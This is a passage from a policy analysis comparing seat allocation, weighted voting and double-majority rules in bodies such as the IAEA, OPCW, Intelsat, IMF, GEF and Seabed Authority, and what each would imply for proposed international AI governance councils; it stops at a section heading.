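Countries have argued about the IAEA's criteria since before the agency existed. In 1956 Egypt said that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. Belgium, which produced uranium, wanted seats for producers because the agency couldn't exist without them. India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. In 1977 Niger said it would be absurd if the regions with the main uranium producers couldn't make themselves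 heard. Congo could make the same argument about cobalt and AI chips.

Repeated attempts to find a better formula failed. In 1988 a working group tried six ways to divide the seats:

- number of member states
- population
- nuclear power
- research capability
- raw materials
- financial contributions

It concluded that no single factor would be enough. In the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of criteria but couldn't agree on how to weight them. An AI body that combined computing power, capability and chips into one score would probably have the same disagreement over weights, which would matter more than the list of criteria.

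Spain's first proposal, in 1982, would have designated members that met a threshold of nuclear generating capacity, which the agency would verify. Spain expected 20 states to qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987, so the number of designated seats would have grown as nuclear power spread. AI capability gets cheaper much faster, and a similar formula could fill the council with frontier states in a few years.

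The actual rule leaves the judgment to the outgoing board, which has an obvious interest in the outcome. Iran has complained since 2015 about the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states. Latin America's designated seat also looks more like the result of a bargain than a measurement of which state is more advanced. Brazil held it in 1957 while Argentina had an elected seat. By 1963 they had swapped, and in 2025 Brazil held the designated seat again. Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026) reported that Brazil won an elected seat in September 2026, so Argentina has presumably returned to the designated one. The arrangement has probably prevented many disputes in the region over who is more advanced.

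Changing the board's composition is very hard once states have agreed on it. Members argued from 1977 to 1999 before they approved a board of 43. Two thirds of the membership must still accept the amendment, and the number required rises as membership grows. By 2025 the amendment had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed. Yet in 1984 the board recommended a designated seat for China unanimously and without discussion. Everyone could see that China belonged there, and nobody had to give up a seat. If AI follows the same pattern, adding an obvious new frontier state will be easy, but removing a former one may be nearly impossible.

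Reserving seats by region can shut out states that no regional group accepts. Area groups at the IAEA don't have to accept new members, and a state outside all the groups can't stand for election. Kazakhstan waited more than thirty years before the Far East group let it in, and Mayhew counts 12 states that are still outside every group. The 1999 amendment would require a list that assigns every state to an area, but 90% of those voting must approve the list, and some governments consider even a draft too sensitive to discuss because they would have to decide where to put Israel.

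### Seats by industry within each region

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares how advanced states' chemical industries are within each region. Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, its Executive Council has 41 members, and each regional group chooses its own members. "As a rule", some of each group's seats go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in the region, according to published international data. These industry seats make up three of Africa's nine seats, four of Asia's nine, one of Eastern Europe's five, three of Latin America and the Caribbean's seven, and five of the ten held by Western Europe and other states. The remaining seat rotates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean.

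This gives the industrial states 16 seats. Substantive decisions need the votes of two thirds of all members, or 28 votes, regardless of how many attend. The other members have only 25 votes, so the industrial states can together block a decision, even by not attending.

They are an unlikely bloc, though. Africa's three hold their seats because their industries are large by African standards, and they may have little in common with Germany. The seats also aren't guaranteed. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe them as a fixed part of each region's share, but the phrase "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions. They also report that Russia lost its place on the council when it stood for re-election.

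An AI council on this pattern would reserve seats for the leading AI countries of Africa and Latin America as well as for the United States and China. Non-frontier states might well prefer this, because it gives every region a stake in the reserved seats. Frontier states would gain less, because most of those seats would go to countries far behind them in AI, and the power to block decisions would belong to the group as a whole.

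### A council of fifteen for superintelligence

The most developed proposal for an AI council with designated seats comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop frontier development altogether. Their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligent AI built with today's methods would kill everyone. The book's website offers the proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, to be in a declared facility under international monitoring.

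*Article III* of the draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban. Each member state has one vote in a conference that sets overall policy and adopts the budget. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have designated seats on the agency's 15-member Executive Council. The conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with fair representation of the world's regions. The draft leaves the details to an annex.

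Each council member has one vote. Eight votes are enough for most decisions, including an inspection of a suspected site. Appointing or recalling the director-general takes two thirds, or ten votes. So does an exemption from the training limits, for example for medical technology. (Article III says that everything except the director-general's job needs only a majority, while Article IV asks for two thirds on exemptions. Negotiators would have to settle which one applies.)

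Together, the ten elected members have exactly the two thirds of votes needed to pass a decision, so they can pass or block anything without the five permanent members. The five can't block anything, even when they all agree. Ten members are also enough for a valid meeting, so the elected members can meet and decide without the five.

| Council | Seats | Designated or industrial | Votes for two thirds | Votes left without them | Can they block a two-thirds vote? |
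|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA board | 35 | 13 | 24 | 22 | Yes |
| OPCW council | 41 | 16 | 28 | 25 | Yes |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | No |

The five designated states hold exactly a third of the fifteen votes, and blocking a two-thirds vote takes more than a third. If a sixth designated seat replaced an elected one, the designated states could block appointments and exemptions, though still not inspections. As written, the draft has the same composition as the Security Council but no veto.

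Eight elected states could therefore send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over the objections of all five permanent members. The United States seems unlikely to agree to this in 2026. The draft does acknowledge that its numbers are guesses and that its writers aren't policymakers or experts in international law. It also assumes that governments already expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Such a government might worry more about its rivals going uninspected than about being outvoted.

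A more practical weakness is that the draft protects its ban unevenly. Exempting one kind of activity requires a two-thirds vote, which is ten votes, but a majority of the members present and voting can raise the training limit for everyone if the director-general proposes it. At a meeting of ten, six votes would be enough, so the two-thirds rule doesn't protect the ban much.

### Whether the permanent five are the right five

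The Security Council's permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. By measured capability, China and the United States clearly belong on a list of frontier states. The United Kingdom's place depends on how one counts DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owns. France's place is doubtful, and Russia has little claim to one. India has a much larger population than any of these three and is building up its own AI industry, but it is not a permanent member and would have to be elected to the Council.

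The draft's enforcement plan makes the choice look stranger. Its agency would monitor the manufacture, testing and packaging of memory and processor chips, and production would stop wherever monitoring was impossible. Most of that work happens in Taiwan and South Korea, with machines from the Netherlands and Japan. The plan would fail without these four, but none of them has a designated seat.

There is a case for the five all the same. The draft allows members to use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against anyone who is building superintelligence. The permanent members have nuclear weapons, and each can veto UN sanctions, so an enforcement system that they opposed wouldn't get far. Borrowing the list also avoids years of argument about criteria, which is no small advantage given what happened at the IAEA. The five are perhaps best understood as the states whose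 resistance could wreck enforcement, and only partly as frontier states. (The institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work later drafted another agreement, centred on the United States and China.)

Wasil and colleagues studied five agreements on technologies with both peaceful and military uses, and suggested two models for AI. The first is a deal between the United States and China, like the START nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. The second is a wider agreement that would represent the whole world but reserve permanent seats, or extra decision-making power, for the leading AI nations.

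Their cases show weaknesses in both models. Under START, a joint commission decided only what both sides accepted, and Russia suspended its participation in the latest treaty in 2023. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a larger group that coordinates export controls by consensus, Russia has held up changes to the lists of controlled goods. Reserved seats and votes avoid that kind of deadlock. But Wasil and colleagues don't work out who could block what, and the power attached to "permanent seats" varies widely. The designated states can stop a budget at the IAEA but can't block anything under the draft treaty.

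Wasil and colleagues left for future work the questions of how to balance global representation with the interests of the leading AI nations in a governance structure, and which decisions that structure should make. Balancing them is hardest if the United States and China are the only frontier states. With one vote each, they can together block a two-thirds vote only in a council of five members or fewer.

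## Votes in proportion to investment or size

A treaty can also give frontier states extra votes. Under *weighted voting*, states hold different numbers of votes, for example in proportion to what they pay. The United States and China could then have real influence in a body of 193 members without reserved seats.

### Why powerful states like weights and poorer ones resist them

Commodity organisations, which manage trade in goods such as tin or sugar, adopted weighted voting after the First World War. It suited them because their work was narrow and export and import figures gave an obvious basis for weighting votes. In 1944 the founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also chose weighted voting, while most UN agencies gave each state one vote.

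A powerful country that pays half of a body's costs will want a matching say in how to spend the money. But weighted voting lets a few rich members outvote a country that pays little, even if most of its neighbors vote with it. According to Forethought's overview of voting structures, developing countries began to push against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1964 they set up a UN trade body, UNCTAD, as an alternative to the existing trade system. Some of them still supported weighted voting in commodity agreements and in development banks, which need rich shareholders in order to lend.

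### Intelsat

In 1964, the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, which built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. They negotiated without the UN or developing countries, partly because the United States wanted weighted votes and expected developing countries to demand equal ones.

The United States could have built the system alone. COMSAT, which Congress created for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the treaty existed. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States shared control anyway because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union by serving developing countries, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or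 let Americans build them.

American officials knew that their advantage was temporary. In a position paper of February 1964, printed in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, they wrote that US bargaining power might be "at its peak during the early years of the system". They expected the Europeans to accept American management for the time being in return for assurances about the permanent arrangements, and the two sides made roughly that deal.

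The interim treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61 of 100 votes. Fifteen European states together had 30.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5. Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone if members with at least 8.5 other votes attended the meeting.

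Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 73.5 votes, which was the largest member's votes plus 12.5 more. Members other than the United States had only 39 votes, so the United States had a single-state veto. The non-European members had 69.5, so the Europeans had a group veto. The Europeans had to vote together to use it, because a proposal would have passed if France alone had sided with the United States and the three non-European allies.

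After 60 days without a decision, the requirement on some matters fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so they and the United States could then outvote a united Europe. Europe alone could therefore delay these decisions for only 60 days, and needed at least one of the three on its side to block them for longer.

It did so only for certain decisions about the first satellites: which type to use, the budget, individual contracts and launches. For other important matters, such as the charges for using the satellites and the terms for new members, the 12.5 requirement never fell. Europe could still lose its veto on those, because new members could take up to 17% of the votes, which reduced everyone else's share. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4%, the United States could get the 12.5 extra votes without Europe. The US share could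 never fall below half.

In practice, members settled most decisions unanimously, with these quotas in the background.

### How the permanent agreement removed the American veto

Talks on the permanent agreement began in 1969, when Intelsat had about 69 members. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that the members wanted an international organisation, not one dominated by the United States. The talks produced the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), which took effect in 1973.

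The agreement tied each member's investment and votes to its use of the satellites. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the agreement divided any excess equally among the other governors. Small investors could combine to reach the threshold for a seat. A group of at least five members from one region could also have a governor regardless of how little they had invested, but the board could have no more than five such governors.

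A substantive proposal could pass the board in either of two ways:

- at least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it, or
- all the governors except three supported it, however few votes they had.

A proposal could pass in two ways, and a blocking minority had to be able to stop both, which took more than a third of the votes and at least four governors. With 40% of the votes, the United States could stop a proposal from passing the first way because the other members had only 60%, but it needed three more governors to stop the second. The country with the most votes therefore no longer had a single-state veto, and small members couldn't block a proposal by numbers alone.

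This is one of the better precedents for AI. It gave a dominant investor a large vote and let it block decisions with a little support from others, but not alone. But the United States accepted these terms only after nine years of control. By then, its satellites covered the globe and it had won the early argument over which kind of satellite to build.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Several governments would own one project, hire one or more companies to build AGI, and ban frontier training outside the project. The note is a work in progress, and its author expects many details to be wrong.

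The plan would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because of their place in the chip supply chain. The plan excludes Taiwan as a founder to make it easier for China to join later, and excludes China because the United States would presumably refuse.

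Votes follow equity, which members buy by investing:

| Who holds the equity | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |

A country is in good standing if it trains no frontier models without permission and doesn't attack members. Half of the 10% is divided equally among these countries, and the other half is divided by population. Non-members in good standing would share the profits, but their equity may carry no votes, because the proposal lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

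Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States can reach alone because everyone else combined has at most 48% of the votes. The paper defends this as faster and more acceptable to Washington.

Major decisions include what values to build into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release the model's weights. They need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States can block them alone, since the others can't reach two thirds of the votes without it. But it needs at least five other founders to pass one, so any four of the smaller founders can also block a major decision, however few votes they hold.

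The plan gives the smaller founders, most of them non-frontier states, a group veto. This is a real check on the United States, but only its allies hold it. The nine founders together have 67% of the votes, just over two thirds, so if they agree, all the other countries can't stop them with the remaining 33%. India, Brazil, Nigeria and the other non-frontier states outside the founding group would have no veto. Neither would China, the other frontier state, even if it bought all the equity on sale.

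The limits on the United States depend heavily on the founders' condition, but the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits it and requires only two thirds of the vote share. Because companies can buy equity without getting votes, the American share of the votes could be well above 52%. If companies bought 12 of the 23 points on sale, and the 10 points for countries in good standing carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78 votes, exactly two thirds. Before any sales, it would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%. Unless the treaty counts unsold and non-voting shares in the total, the United States could make every major decision alone at first.

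Hardware would enforce part of the bargain. The project would encrypt the model's weights and split the key so that unlocking them would take two thirds of the founders. Leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. The proposal doesn't specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, each founder would come very close to having a veto over running the system, regardless of the treaty's voting rules. The author suspects that the United States wouldn't accept the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

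In return, the United States would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. It depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites. This gives the Netherlands or Japan a stronger bargaining position than Europe had in 1964, which may also lead them to hold out longer for a better deal.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* admits, in a footnote to its newsletter version, that its plan underrepresents most of humanity. It argues that the plan may still be the best feasible option if the project can't succeed without the United States and the United States won't accept less influence. The author has also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI safe.

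### How 16% of the votes becomes a veto

A state can block decisions with far less than 52% of the votes. The IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives members votes mainly according to their financial contributions, which broadly reflect the size of their economies. Most day-to-day decisions need half of the votes, but amendments and changes to the contributions need 85%. The United States has 16.49%, so it can block these alone, because the other members together have only 83.51%.

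Requiring an 83% majority would remove this veto without reducing the United States' votes. Drafters who want weighted votes without a single-state veto therefore have to set the required majority and the largest voting share together. A member with 52% of the votes could block decisions under any majority rule, so Intelsat needed a voting cap and a second way to pass decisions.

The IMF's high required majority also restricts the United States. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Leech that found the country's Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, drops steeply as the required majority rises. The members of the European Union together hold about a quarter of the votes, so they too have a veto whenever they agree.

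The United States can use its veto to block changes to the vote shares, because those changes also require 85% of the votes. If members again applied the formula they used in 2010, China would gain more than seven percentage points and the United States would lose around 2.5, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. That would leave the United States with about 14% and no veto. The most recent agreed increase in contributions leaves every member's share of the votes unchanged, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*.

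China's share of world GDP rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but it still has only about 6% of IMF votes. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that many observers see this gap as one reason China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China has 26.4% of the votes at the bank, whose most important decisions need three quarters, so it can veto them alone.

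Fixed voting weights would be risky for an AI body. The ranking of AI developers could change much faster than the ranking of economies, and a state with too few votes for its new position may build a rival organisation. Recalculating the weights every year, as Intelsat did, would help, but only if no member could veto the new figures.

### Weights by population and GDP

Votes could also depend on population and GDP. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants states to write an AI treaty in an assembly modelled on the convention that drafted the US constitution. (The Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control.) In *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* (2024), he proposes weighting the assembly's votes this way at first, because states differ enormously in power and three billion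 people can't read or have no internet access.

He gives no formula, so the table assumes that each factor counts for half and that every country joins. The figures are rounded, and the European Union counts as one bloc.

| | Population | GDP at market prices | GDP adjusted for living costs | Votes with market GDP | Votes with adjusted GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 26% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
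| China | 17% | 18% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| India | 18% | 4% | 8% | 11% | 13% |
| European Union | 5% | 17% | 14% | 11% | 10% |

India gets a far larger share of the votes than at the IMF, where it has less than 3%. The United States gets fewer votes than China on either measure. It also gets a third fewer votes under one ordinary way of counting GDP than under the other, so negotiators would fight hard over which to use.

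No state could block a two-thirds vote alone. With market GDP, the United States and China would together have about a third of the votes, so a small revision of the statistics could create or remove their joint veto. With adjusted GDP, they would have 28% and would need an ally such as India to block a vote. An 85% rule like the IMF's would give China a veto of its own with either measure, while the United States would be on the borderline with market GDP and well short with adjusted GDP.

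These weights come closer than the Forethought plan to representing both groups without a veto, but it would be much harder to persuade the United States to accept them. Guerreschi proposes starting without the superpowers. The first members would build a shared laboratory for upwards of $15 billion, and its benefits would attract the others. If the United States and China stayed out at first, India would have about 16% of the votes. The budget looks small, however, because Forethought projects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A $15 billion laboratory would therefore give frontier states little reason to join quickly.

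### Paying and being affected

A country that invested nothing in an AI system can still suffer a cyberattack or lose jobs because of it. Votes in proportion to investment reflect investors' risk of losing money but not these risks. Under the Forethought plan, Barbados would receive about 0.03% of the equity as a country in good standing, perhaps without votes.

Intelsat had less of this problem because members voted according to how much they used the satellites. The heaviest users paid the most and had the most to lose from a bad decision. The choice of measure still mattered, because the first shares were based on estimates of telephone traffic that included long domestic calls, and calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American figure.

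Population is a better measure of how many people a decision affects, and GDP is arguably a rough measure of how much economic activity is at stake. Neither measures which states are most at risk. A small state with weak cyber defences may be in more danger than a large one with good ones.

According to *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (Nordquist and Christoph, 2024), low-income and lower-middle-income countries have more votes at the IMF and World Bank than their share of world GDP at market prices would give them. Poor countries therefore do not always do badly under weighted voting, and their complaint is partly that economic size is the wrong standard.

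Supporters of weighted voting reply that the largest investors will otherwise stay out, leaving the body with little to govern. Forethought's overview gives two examples. A planned International Trade Organization failed in the 1940s because its votes didn't favor Western powers, and the United States refused to join the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted voting there. Both accounts are simplified, since the treaties also had other opponents in Congress. But the pattern is plausible for bodies that control money or valuable technology.

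The evidence for weighted votes is weaker for bodies that are mainly forums for negotiation. Western powers joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which replaced the failed International Trade Organization, even though it gave every member one vote. They did so because it was mostly a negotiating forum and they could leave easily. An AI body that owns data centres would probably need weighted votes, but one that only publishes research probably wouldn't.

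The argument for weights also doesn't require the largest investor to have a permanent veto. Intelsat's members agreed in 1964 to renegotiate, and the Forethought plan has a similar clause, under which permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. But a promise to renegotiate protects other countries less with AGI. Europe could wait nine years for a fairer share of a satellite network because the network would still be there to govern. If AGI is as powerful as the plan assumes, the country that controls it for the first five years may no longer need anyone's agreement.

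## Separate majorities for each side

Under the Forethought plan, most countries would have to trust a promise to renegotiate later. A *double majority* rule, which requires a majority in each of two groups or by each of two counts, would protect them from the first day. In an AI body, a proposal would pass only if most frontier states and most non-frontier states supported it.

The rule gives both groups a veto, so it does not change the proven result that at least one of two united groups can always block the other. It is meant to do this without giving a veto to any single state, but whether it succeeds depends on how many states are in each group. Three bodies that governments agreed on between 1990 and 1994 use versions of the rule. They deal with the ozone layer, the wider environment and the deep seabed.

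### The ozone fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. India and China stayed out until rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs through a Multilateral Fund. The two sides then had to settle who would control the money. Rich countries preferred votes in proportion to payments, as at the World Bank, while developing countries preferred one vote per country, as in the UN. Neither side got the system it preferred (Jakobeit 2004, *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*).

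The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee* give seven seats to developing countries and seven to developed ones. Each group picks its own members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. The committee tries for consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of each group.

When all 14 vote, a proposal needs ten votes, with at least four from each side. Four members of the same group can block it, because only three of that group are left to support it. Otherwise, blocking takes five members across the two groups. But only members who are "present and voting" count, so if six developed countries abstain, the seventh can block a decision alone.

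The members have rarely needed the voting rule. Jakobeit found that they still usually decided by consensus in 2004, and that the fears both sides had voiced beforehand had mostly faded. The Multilateral Fund pays to close factories that make the chemicals, convert others, and train technicians and customs officers. Countries have since phased out nearly all of the substances the Protocol first covered. The voting rule deserves only part of the credit, because industry also found affordable substitutes and the Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Still, donors and recipients have shared control of a fund that neither side would have let the other run alone.

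### The Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) gives developing countries grants for environmental projects, including on climate, biodiversity and pollution. The World Bank dominated its pilot phase, from 1991 to 1994. Developing countries objected, and they had some leverage because the members of the new UN conventions on climate and biodiversity had accepted the GEF as their funding source only provisionally, and had made a permanent role conditional on reform. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025), the 1994 reform replaced the Bank's weighted voting in response to developing countries' calls for democratic decisions.

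The GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* sets up a Council of 32 members, with 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. In a formal vote, each member casts the votes of all the countries it represents, and may split them. A proposal passes if its supporters make up 60% of all participating countries and have made 60% of all contributions since the GEF began.

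The GEF's *Organization* page lists 186 participants, so a proposal needs the support of 112, and 75 can block it. Donors who together have given more than 40% of the money can also block it. No country has given nearly that much, so none can block a proposal alone, but three or four of the largest donors together probably could. Both majorities are calculated from all participants and all contributions, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

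*Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo, 2009), an evaluation, found that the Council had never held a formal vote. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office (2017) still described the Council's decisions as consensual. The GEF (2024) rules discourage voting by requiring a member to put the motion in writing and normally delaying the vote until the next Council meeting, about six months later. If an AI body had the same rule, a developer might replace a model before the body could vote on it.

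Much of the bargaining takes place outside the Council. Every four years, donors negotiate how much to give and which priorities to fund. Pérez del Castillo interviewed 31 of the 32 Council members and a sample of 30 countries without a seat, and 74% of interviewees said these talks largely shaped the objectives the Council later adopted. Recipients seemed resigned to this. In June 2009 the Council agreed to let four recipient representatives into the talks.

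Donors can also withhold payment. The United States owes $238 million of the roughly $240 million in overdue contributions that GEF (2025) lists. Only money paid counts towards a donor's votes, but the overdue sum is about 1% of everything donors have ever pledged, so donors lose little voting power by withholding it.

The recipients' veto is harder to use than it looks. In 2009 one Council member spoke for 16 Caribbean countries and another for 14 Pacific islands, while ten members, mostly from large donors, represented only their own country. Among recipient countries without a Council seat, 87% were dissatisfied with how their groups worked. Jakobeit adds that members from developing countries often lacked the technical staff to argue their case. This problem would probably be worse in AI, where a small government would have to judge safety tests on models it has never run.

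By September 2025 the GEF had approved $24.6 billion in funding (GEF 2025). In the 2017 evaluation, 73% of survey respondents called it effectively governed, but most of them worked for or with the GEF. Donors kept paying and recipients kept taking part for three decades, which is the most that can be said for the voting rule.

### The seabed

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining for metals on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set out its original design in 1982. Industrial countries disliked the terms, which would have obliged mining companies to share technology, limited production, and made members finance a mining enterprise run by the Authority. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the convention, almost all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council*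 (1994). The convention was about to take effect without the countries that had the money and technology to mine.

Governments therefore rewrote the seabed rules before they came into force. The preamble to the new agreement, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, cites "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches" and the wish for universal participation. The agreement, adopted as the UN General Assembly's *A/RES/48/263* (1994), removed or weakened the disputed terms and divided the Authority's 36-member Council into four voting chambers:

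- four of the largest consumers of the minerals found on the seabed
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining
- four countries that export the same minerals from mines on land
- the developing countries among the other 24 members

A substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes, which is 24 if everyone votes, and it fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Forethought points out that a tie within a chamber doesn't block a decision. Three of the four investors can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support, while opponents spread across the chambers need 13 votes. Decisions on how to share mining proceeds require consensus, so any member can block them. Wolfrum (1995) notes that many questions also need both the Council and the Assembly of all members, one to propose and the other to decide.

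| Body | Needed to pass if all vote | Smallest blocking minority | Formal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | 10 of 14 members, including 4 of the 7 in each group | 4 members of one group (otherwise any 5) | Consensus was the norm as of 2004 |
| GEF | 60% of 186 countries and 60% of contributions | 75 countries, or donors of over 40% of the money | None by 2009 |
| Seabed Authority | 24 of 36 members, with no chamber mostly opposed | 3 members of a four-member chamber (otherwise up to 13) | Poorly documented |

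The rewrite brought in most of the industrial countries. The status record for the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) lists 151 parties. The United States isn't one of them, although the agreement reserves a place for it among the consumers if it joins.

The Clinton administration signed the agreement in 1994 with the chambers in it, so the American wish for weighted voting can't fully explain why the country has stayed out. The Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes, has never voted on it. Opponents in the Senate object to sharing royalties with other governments and to giving an international body authority over American companies. Just over a third of senators can therefore keep the country out of a body whose voting rule the administration accepted, and they could do the same with an AI treaty.

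The United States also has an outside option, meaning what a state can get by staying out. In April 2025 President Trump ordered faster permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts by the end of that year, but its members still hadn't agreed on rules for commercial mining.

### When the frontier group has only two members

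If only the United States and China count as frontier states, the Multilateral Fund's rule gives each of them a veto, because a majority of two members is two, whereas a majority of seven is four. The table shows how this changes with a larger frontier group, assuming that every member votes.

| Frontier states | Yes votes needed | States that can block | States that can block if a tie is enough to pass |
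|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

A third member would end the single-state vetoes in the frontier group, but the two superpowers would care which country it was. If it were the United Kingdom, the United States and Britain could outvote China, which would then depend on the non-frontier states to stop a proposal. If it were Russia, the United States would worry about being outvoted in the same way. A group of five might add Britain, France and South Korea, all American allies. China would then need any two other members to block a proposal within the group.

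If the frontier group grew to eight states, it might no longer represent the frontier. It could, for example, include Japan, the Netherlands and India, which qualify, if at all, through their role in the chip industry or their potential in AI. Five of the eight could then approve a limit on training while the United States, China and Britain opposed it. The countries where companies build the leading models would lose the protection the group was meant to give them.

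Another option is to use the Seabed Authority's wording, under which a proposal fails only if a majority of the frontier group opposes it. Two members would then have to vote against a proposal to block it, so neither the United States nor China could do so alone. But either could be bound by a decision that its rival and most non-frontier states supported. The White House, which rejects global governance of AI altogether, would hardly accept that.

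Abstention might be easier to accept. If the rule counts only states that vote, one superpower can abstain and leave the decision to the other. China has often abstained in the UN Security Council when it disliked a resolution but didn't want to block it. Both superpowers keep their vetoes under this rule, but can more easily choose not to use them.

Copying the GEF's rule would make things worse. If an AI body required the support of 60% of its members and of countries with 60% of the world's AI computing power, the United States could block any decision alone, since it probably has far more than 40% of that computing power. The GEF avoids this problem because many countries share the cost. The GEF also counts contributions cumulatively. If an AI body did the same, a country that invested early would keep its voting power after falling behind.

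### Giving votes to companies

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has proposed dividing votes between states and companies. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from about 2023, describes a forum under the G20 that would write standards for national regulators to apply. The forum would not be a treaty body, partly because SCSP doubts that the United States would ratify a treaty.

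The members would be the G20, any other state that is home to a generative AI company above some threshold of computing power, and the companies themselves. SCSP gives the United Arab Emirates as an example of a state that would join this way. It also wants China inside, so that China has less reason to gather countries around rival rules. (China did found its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026.)

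SCSP calls the voting system "double-weighted". States together would have twice as many votes as companies, or two thirds of the total. Each state's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it has, with a minimum of one vote.

For example, the forum might have 20 states and 12 companies, of which seven are American, three Chinese, one French and one Emirati. (This leaves out the European Union and the African Union, which also belong to the G20.) The United States would have seven of the 28 state votes, China three, and the other 18 states one each. If the companies split their third of the total equally, the result would be:

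| | Government's share | Its companies' share | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17% | 19% | 36% |
| China | 7% | 8% | 15% |
| The other 18 states | 43% | 6% | 48% |

SCSP doesn't specify what majority a decision needs, and who could pass or block one depends on that. With a simple majority, the states could outvote the companies if they all agreed. Without the United States, the other 19 governments would have exactly half of the votes, so they would need at least one company to pass anything. With a two-thirds majority, the American government and American companies could block a decision together, though neither could alone. With a three-quarters majority, the companies could block any decision by voting together.

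SCSP also doesn't specify the threshold for computing power. A low threshold would admit more companies and change how many votes each state gets. A government could gain votes if one of its companies split in two, and lose them if two merged. SCSP also doesn't say how companies would divide their votes among themselves. It would set their share of the budget by market value, and if votes were divided the same way, a few American companies would hold almost all of them.

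SCSP's proposal does not require separate majorities of states and of companies, although its name suggests a double majority. The companies also come mostly from the same countries that dominate the group of states. In the example, company votes more than double the American share if the companies vote with their government. They might not, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already disagreed with the White House over international standards. Most non-frontier states would have no seat of their own, because they neither belong to the G20 nor have a qualifying company.

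### What happens when the groups disagree

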